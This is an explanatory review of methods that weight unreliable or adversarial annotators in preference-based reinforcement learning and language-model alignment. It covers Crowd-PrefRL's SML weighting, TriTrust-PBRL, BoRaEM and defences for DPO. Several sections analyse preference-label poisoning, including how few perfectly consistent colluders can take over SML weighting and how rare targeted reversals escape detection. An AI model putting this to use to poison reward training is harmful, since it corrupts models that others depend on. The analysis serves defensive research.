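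After one round of feedback, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on oracle labels in all three tasks, even running, where the two sets of labels matched least. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped, and Crowd-PrefRL does not allow ties. After the last round, the human-trained agents did worse, earning 80% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward for walking and 61% for standing, compared with 91% and 96% for the oracle-trained agents. Crowd-PrefRL also keeps training its agents long after the last feedback session, so its returns may not stay close to the oracle's with human labels.

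Strong agreement did not make labels more useful. Reward models trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement produced worse walking and standing than models trained on 100 random pairs, and only slightly better running.

The gap is smaller in other comparisons. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones, though on one walker dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

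Chhan and colleagues promised a human-subjects study in both versions of the paper, but neither that study nor an independent replication appears to have followed. Hosseini and colleagues discuss Crowd-PrefRL but did not include it in their comparison, and their annotators are simulated. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also estimate the reliability of simulated trainers.

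The closest test with real people is *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which used feedback from 50 people who had each rated an agent's behaviour moment by moment in three video-game-like tasks. Ji and Chen trained a reward model for each person and had the models vote, with equal weights, on which of two clips was better. Agents trained on these votes did about as well when all 50 people were included as when only the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests were. Agents trained on one person's model did worse across all 50 people than across those 15.

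Merging many people's judgements can therefore work outside simulation, though Ji and Chen did not test reliability weights. They also found that agents trained with the size of each majority performed better than agents trained only with the winner of each vote. SML keeps only the winner, so Crowd-PrefRL's reward model treats a narrow split and a unanimous answer as equally strong evidence.

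## How far does it protect against poisoned preference labels?

A small share of corrupted labels can damage a reward model's safety judgments in a way that a test of ordinary chat would miss. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for language models on about 102,000 preference pairs, then trained new ones after reversing a small, carefully selected share of the labels. The new models scored much lower on a benchmark's safety questions but almost the same on its chat questions.

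How much corruption an attacker needs depends on the goal. Yang, Xu and Lai (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026) studied label reversals in data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the number of reversals needed grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target. A drastic change therefore takes many reversals, and an attacker who can reverse only a limited number of labels cannot reach some targets. Attackers who can only add new comparisons may also need many, because Nika and colleagues found that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

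Crowd-PrefRL combines annotators' labels by vote before they become training data, and even an unweighted vote gives some protection. If fourteen independent annotators are each right 75% of the time, they split seven to seven on only about 3% of pairs. A fifteenth who lies can change the majority's answer only on those pairs. In the earlier example where half the pairs are hard for everyone, the fourteen split evenly on about 10% of pairs. How much protection the SML weights add depends on how the bad annotators behave.

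### Random and inverted annotators

A random annotator's labels don't covary with anyone else's, so their weight approaches zero as the number of pairs grows. In a crowd of nine honest annotators who are right 75% of the time and six who guess, majority vote would be right on about 90% of pairs, and SML with exact weights on 95%. In a session of 100 pairs, the guessers' weights would scatter around zero, so SML would lose part of its gain over majority vote.

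Inverted annotators get negative weights, so one who always gives the wrong label is as useful as one who is always right. Chhan and colleagues saw both patterns in their 2024 test with random and inverted annotators.

This works only if the eigenvector has the right overall sign, which SML sets by assuming that most annotators are better than random. Suppose seven honest annotators are right 75% of the time and eight inverted ones are right 25% of the time. Majority vote would be right on about 44% of pairs. Weighting improves the labels when most annotators are better than random, but here SML would treat the eight as the honest annotators, reverse the other seven's labels, and be right on about 2% of pairs.

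### Annotators who agree on something else

Parisi and colleagues worked out what happens to SML when a cartel labels towards a target other than the truth. Let $\xi_j$ be the balanced accuracy of member $j$ measured against the cartel's target, and $\pi_c$ the balanced accuracy of the target itself measured against the truth. The covariance between an honest annotator $i$ and a cartel member $j$ is then

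$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_c - 1)(2\xi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

If the target is unrelated to the truth, $\pi_c$ is ½ and this covariance is zero. The off-diagonal entries then form two separate blocks, one for each group. Each block has its own eigenvector, which gives weights to that group and zeros to everyone else. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the two eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_{\text{honest}} = (1-b^2)\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{honest}} (2\pi_j - 1)^2, \qquad \lambda_{\text{cartel}} = (1-b^2)\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{cartel}} (2\xi_j - 1)^2$$

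SML takes its weights from the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. If the honest group's eigenvalue is larger, SML gives no weight to the cartel, given enough pairs, but if the cartel's is larger, it gives no weight to anyone else.

The factor 1 − b² is common to both groups' scores, so the comparison depends only on their sums of squares, and squaring gives consistent annotators disproportionate weight. An honest annotator who is right 75% of the time adds 0.25 to the honest group's sum, while a cartel member who always follows the target adds 1 to the cartel's. One perfectly consistent colluder therefore offsets four honest annotators with 75% accuracy, or 25 with 60% accuracy.

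Parisi and colleagues tested SML against cartels in simulations with 100 classifiers. With 20 cartel members, SML was nearly perfect, while majority vote did much worse. With 33, SML still beat majority vote and usually gave the most accurate classifier the largest weight.

Each member of their cartel matched its target only 70% of the time, though, and so added just 0.16 to the cartel's score. The 20 members scored 3.2 in total, against about 7.5 for the 80 honest classifiers, whose balanced accuracies ranged from 30% to 80%. By the same arithmetic, about nine perfectly consistent members out of 100 classifiers would have been enough to take over. SML withstood the cartel of 20, but the simulations didn't test a smaller, more consistent one.

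The table applies the theorem to crowds of 15, the size that Chhan and colleagues used in 2025. The honest annotators are right 75% of the time, and the colluders always agree on a target unrelated to the truth. The results are calculated rather than experimental, and they assume enough pairs to measure every covariance exactly. The last two rows drop the theorem's assumption of independent errors and use the earlier example of shared difficulty.

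| Crowd | Honest score | Colluders' score | SML correct | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 honest, 2 colluding | 3.25 | 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 11 honest, 4 colluding | 2.75 | 4 | 50% | 86% |
| 11 honest, 4 colluding, shared difficulty | 4.5 | 4 | 82% | 78% |
| 10 honest, 5 colluding, shared difficulty | 4.1 | 5 | 50% | 77% |

Against two colluders, SML does slightly better than majority vote. Against four, the honest group scores 11 × 0.25 = 2.75 and the colluders score 4, so SML copies the colluders and is right half the time. Majority vote's accuracy declines gradually as colluders join, because each has only one vote, whereas SML's drops sharply once they pass the threshold. The harm is also worse than being right half the time suggests, because the merged labels would consistently reflect the colluders' goal and the reward model would learn it.

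Shared difficulty helps the honest group here by raising the covariance between honest annotators from 0.25 to 0.41, so four colluders fail but five succeed. However, a lead of 4.5 to 4 is small enough that chance could reverse it in a session of 100 pairs. Chhan and colleagues may have left the diagonal of the covariance matrix uncorrected, which changes the scores but not the winner in any row.

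Crowd-PrefRL's test of differing goals, with eleven annotators against four, could not have revealed this weakness. If the two groups were equally careful, their scores were in the ratio 11 to 4, so the larger group was bound to win.

Someone who inspected the matrix's eigenvalues might notice a takeover. A crowd with one shared truth and independent errors has a single large eigenvalue once the diagonal is corrected, whereas the crowd in the table's second row has two, 4 and 2.75. Parisi and colleagues conjecture that each additional independent cartel adds one more. A second large eigenvalue doesn't prove collusion, though. In real datasets where many algorithms did little better than chance, Parisi and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue made up only 51% of the total on average and the next 15%, a pattern they compare to a cartel's. The eigenvalues also don't show which group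 is right.

### Dissent and rare lies

Labels don't show why people agree. Four people who conspire to reward high jumps and four who sincerely prefer them can give identical labels, and SML will then give them identical weights. If the sincere group is outnumbered, its weights may fall below zero, and SML will then count its members' votes against what they want. If the group is consistent enough to win, it imposes its taste on everyone else. The weights may help to find such a group, but somebody would still have to ask its members why they disagree.

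One weight per person cannot protect against rare, targeted corruption either. Someone who is normally right 90% of the time but reverses their judgement on a chosen 2% of pairs is still right about 88% of the time overall, so SML still gives their labels a high weight, even on the pairs they corrupt.

### What the data must contain

SML can compare two people only on pairs that both judged, and it needs to know which labels came from the same person. Many preference datasets fail one or both requirements. The InstructGPT team collected only one label for most comparisons. The usual format for DPO data, which Yang and colleagues use in their work on robust training, contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with no record of who chose between them. Each identity must also belong to a different person, because one person with four accounts can act as a cartel of four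 whose labels always agree.

### Learning trust without repeated labels

Hosseini and colleagues remove the need for repeated labelling. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each annotator $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$, which can be negative, and puts it inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_k[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's total score for a segment. Training adjusts the reward model and the trust values together. If A scores one point more than B and the annotator's trust is −1, the formula gives a 27% chance that the annotator will vote for A. A vote for B is therefore more likely, and training on it pushes the reward model to score A even higher. Everyone's labels train the same reward model, so annotators can be compared through it without judging the same pairs, and each label can go towards a new pair.

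A version of the sign problem arises here too, because reversing the reward and every trust value at once leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores every segment at zero, which lets the majority set the initial direction. In simulations, the learned reward pointed the right way in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one inverted annotator, but it never did with one reliable annotator and three inverted ones. When training began from a large random reward instead, the learned reward pointed the right way in only 36% of runs with the mostly reliable crowd.

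In simulation, with one inverted annotator out of four, agents trained with the method succeeded about 85% of the time at a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into. Agents trained with the standard method, which treats all labels alike, had a success rate near zero. In a walking task with two reliable annotators and three random ones, agents trained with the method earned a return of 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random annotator with an inverted one raised the return to 533, because the method can learn from reversed labels but not from random ones.

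TriTrust-PBRL still needs annotator identities, and it needs reliable annotators to outnumber those who invert their labels. When an annotator reversed a random quarter or half of their labels, the method gave them trust near zero or slightly above it, which reduced their influence but didn't correct the reversed labels. A person who lies on 2% of pairs would presumably keep nearly full trust. Hosseini and colleagues did not test a group of annotators with its own shared target. Their proof that the labels determine the reward, up to its sign and an added constant, assumes that annotators label some of the same pairs, but the annotators in their experiments with agents had no pairs in common.

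Better evidence with human labels comes from ranking. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a fixed list of items. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, estimates the items' scores and the workers' competence together, without test questions. They ran it on about 250,000 comparisons in which 4,091 people picked the older of two people from photographs of their faces.

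Estimating competence made almost no difference on the original data. BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, against 79.0% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. Estimating competence helped more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers who answered at random, favoured one side of the screen, inverted their answers, or mixed these behaviours. As spammers rose to 44% of the workforce, BoRaEM and two similar methods held up best, while several methods that do not estimate competence got much worse.

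BoRaEM doesn't need several workers to label the same pair, but it does need to know which worker gave each label. None of the added spammers worked towards a shared target. BoRaEM also scores only the items on its list, and Crowd-PrefRL's agent produces new clips in every session, so BoRaEM would need a reward model like TriTrust-PBRL's to score them.

### Weighting pairs as well as people

Reliability weighting has reached language models too. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, extend the Dawid-Skene approach to three answers: A, B or a tie. Annotators don't have to label every pair. Once the method has estimated how reliable they are, it gives each pair a weight in training according to how strongly the reliable annotators agree:

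$$s = 1 - H, \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and the setting λ controls how sharply the weight rises. If five annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gives an $s$ of 1 and a 3–2 vote about 0.03. The weight never drops below one half, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

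This keeps some of the information SML discards about the size of each majority, and Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods. But their method is built for data with several identified annotators per pair, and it assumes each comparison has a single true preference. It also treats agreement among annotators as grounds for confidence, and a cartel can easily produce agreement.

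Defending against targeted reversals requires examining the pairs themselves. Yang and colleagues propose a defence for DPO that does this without annotator identities. It assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K labels, a number the user has to guess. It calculates how far reversing each label could shift training, then removes or down-weights the K pairs with the largest possible effect. Because it does not try to identify corrupt labels, it also discards or weakens uncorrupted labels on influential pairs. It helps most when the attacker has concentrated on those pairs.
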